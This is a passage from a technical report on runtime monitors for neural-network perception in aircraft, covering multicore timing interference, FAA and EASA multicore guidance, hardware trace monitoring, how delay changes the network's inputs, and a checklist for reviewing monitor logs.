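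The order of the work also matters, because a monitor that runs last will not finish checking the image if its time window closes after 50 ms. The software must not treat the missing verdict as approval, or the monitor will stop protecting the aircraft when the processor is busiest. The team should write and test a requirement for this case.

Partitioning does not automatically prevent the problem. ARINC 653 time windows control which partition runs on a core, but applications on different cores can still interfere with each other by competing for memory. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains that the scheduling algorithm does not control this interference.

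### The multicore guidance

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193, 2024) covers processors with at least two active cores that host software at Level A, B or C. It warns that interference can greatly increase worst-case execution times and make data arrive at irregular intervals. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) similarly warns that safety-critical functions may not have enough time to finish. Both documents are directly relevant to the execution time a monitor adds, though neither is about learned components.

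Under the FAA's rules, an applicant may measure each application's execution time separately if it has shown that partitions on all cores are robustly separated in both time and resources. Otherwise, it may do so only for software whose interference it has dealt with. For all other software, it should confirm the worst-case execution time on the target processor with all the software running in its final configuration. A timing test that omitted the monitor or left the other cores idle would not meet that condition.

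Adding a monitor can also make AC 20-193 apply where it otherwise would not. Suppose a multicore processor hosts only a Level D network, so the guidance does not apply. The team then adds a Level B monitor to the same processor, hoping to justify the network's lower level. Because the processor now hosts Level B software, the team has to meet the multicore objectives for Levels A and B. It should count that work as part of the monitor's cost when comparing it with the cost of developing the network to a higher level.

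The guidance makes an exception for graphics processors only if conventional avionics databuses are their sole link to the other cores, so a graphics processor that shares memory with the main cores does not qualify.

The FAA also suggests considering a "safety net" that is independent of the multicore processor and can include passive monitoring. This is the closest the FAA comes to endorsing a runtime monitor in the document. However, the safety net is meant to handle processor failures, so the FAA is not offering credit for detecting a network's mistakes. A monitor on another core of the same chip also would not be independent of the processor.

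### Monitoring with less disturbance

Speeding up inference can free processor time for a monitor. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) describes generated inference code running on four Arm cores. The most parallel part of the network took 186 million processor cycles instead of 272 million, about 31% fewer. But inference then occupies all four cores, and its tasks can interfere with one another.

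Better hardware could remove much of the interference. *MultiVic* (2025) presents a multicore processor for neural networks in which each core works from its own local memory. A central core transfers data on a fixed schedule, so the cores do not compete for access to main memory. The monitor's effect on timing would be easier to predict on such a processor.

The monitor can also run outside the program, on separate hardware that checks the processor's trace (its record of the instructions it executes). *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) proposes comparing the trace with a validated model of the program, partly because separate hardware would be harder for an attacker to tamper with. *CTTE* (2026) describes a trace unit that can report the current instruction, exceptions, and the addresses and values of data. Engineers can send these events to an on-chip monitor without disturbing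 the ordinary trace or evidence based on it. The design provides only the connection, and the paper does not test a monitor that uses it.

Programmable logic chips (FPGAs) offer a similar benefit. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) explains that a hardware monitor can give a verdict within a few clock cycles without affecting the timing of the monitored system. The connection between the processor and the FPGA has limited bandwidth and adds delay, so some designs check only the traffic on the processor's bus.

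These methods make the equivalence premise much easier to defend because they leave the program unchanged, but they do little to define a perception error. When the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, it executes almost the same instructions as when it is right, so a monitor of the program's path would not detect the error. The GPS check needs only a few numbers per image, so it is better suited to external hardware than a monitor that needs every activation in the network.

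### How delay changes the network's inputs

Every build receives the same inputs when the team replays recorded images at the right pace, but in an aircraft, late results can change the network's next inputs.

The simplest effect is skipped images. If the software takes 50.8 ms to process an image and then waits for the next 50 ms cycle, it processes only every other image. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft moves 7 metres between processed images instead of 3.5. A monitor that rejects sudden jumps in position might then raise a false alarm, even though the network analysed each processed image correctly.

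The effect is stronger if the network's output steers the aircraft. Suppose a network guides a taxiing aircraft along the centreline, and each correction moves the aircraft by 80% of the distance from the centreline that the network last measured. The aircraft starts 5 metres right of the centreline. The table compares corrections based on current measurements with corrections based on measurements one step old. Negative numbers are positions left of the centreline.

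| Step | Current measurement | Measurement one step old |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 m | 5 m |
| 1 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 0.2 m | −3 m |
| 3 | 0.04 m | −3.8 m |
| 4 | 0.008 m | −1.4 m |

With the delay, the aircraft keeps correcting for an error it has already fixed and swings almost 4 metres to the other side. The camera now records the taxiway from positions it would never reach with up-to-date measurements. If the training images did not include those positions, the network may make new mistakes, which lead to worse steering and images even less like those it was trained on.

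If a test-only monitor delays the software enough to change the aircraft's path, the test logs would describe a different flight from the one the aircraft would make without the monitor. Removing the monitor could therefore take the aircraft to places that the tests never covered. The team should use recorded images to compare the builds with and without the monitor, then test the flight build in a simulation with realistic timing where the build's outputs control the aircraft.

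A monitor's interventions also change the inputs, even if the monitor takes no time to run. If it removes the runway finder's position, the pilot may fly the rest of the approach differently. To work around this problem, Terrosi and colleagues first recorded each simulated drive without the monitor until the car crashed. They then replayed the same actions and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor had been active for the whole drive, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. However, their method misses accidents that false alarms cause, such as another car hitting the braking car from behind.

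### A checklist for monitor logs

A log with no alarms may be incomplete. At one image every 50 ms, an hour of testing produces 72,000 images. If the log contains 71,100 verdicts, the monitor failed to check 900 images, or 1.25% of them. They may have arrived when the processor was busiest, so a reviewer should ask about them before weighing the absence of alarms as evidence.

Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, have worked on a guide for certifying multicore processors. No authority appears to have published one for monitor logs. A reviewer could start with these questions:

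| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Will this monitor fly? | If not, a comparison of the builds with and without it. If so, the same version, thresholds and logging in the tests and on the aircraft |
| What exact condition does it check? | A formula or limit that traces to a requirement, not a general aim such as "detect unusual images" |
| Who decided which outputs were wrong? | Labels or another independent reference, with a scoring rule chosen before the tests and based on the hazard |
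| What is the miss rate? | The number of real network errors behind the figure, and separate results for difficult conditions |
| Which network did the team test? | The same trained weights as on the aircraft, or new measurements after retraining |
| How often does it raise false alarms? | A rate per flight or approach, and an analysis of what each false alarm could cause |
| Was it working during the tests? | Alarms from deliberate failures, injected with the same configuration |
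| Did it check every image? | Equal numbers of images and verdicts, or an explanation for each gap |
| What happens if a verdict is late or missing? | A requirement for a safe response, and a test that triggers it |
| Who measured the timing, and how? | Measurements on the target computer with all the other software running, unless the applicant has shown that it can measure separately |
| Could the outputs affect later inputs? | Tests in which the software controls the simulated aircraft, as well as replayed recordings |
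| Can the network and monitor fail together? | An analysis of shared sensors, data, memory and processor cores |
| What does the applicant want the log to prove? | A named objective and a claim limited to the tested conditions |
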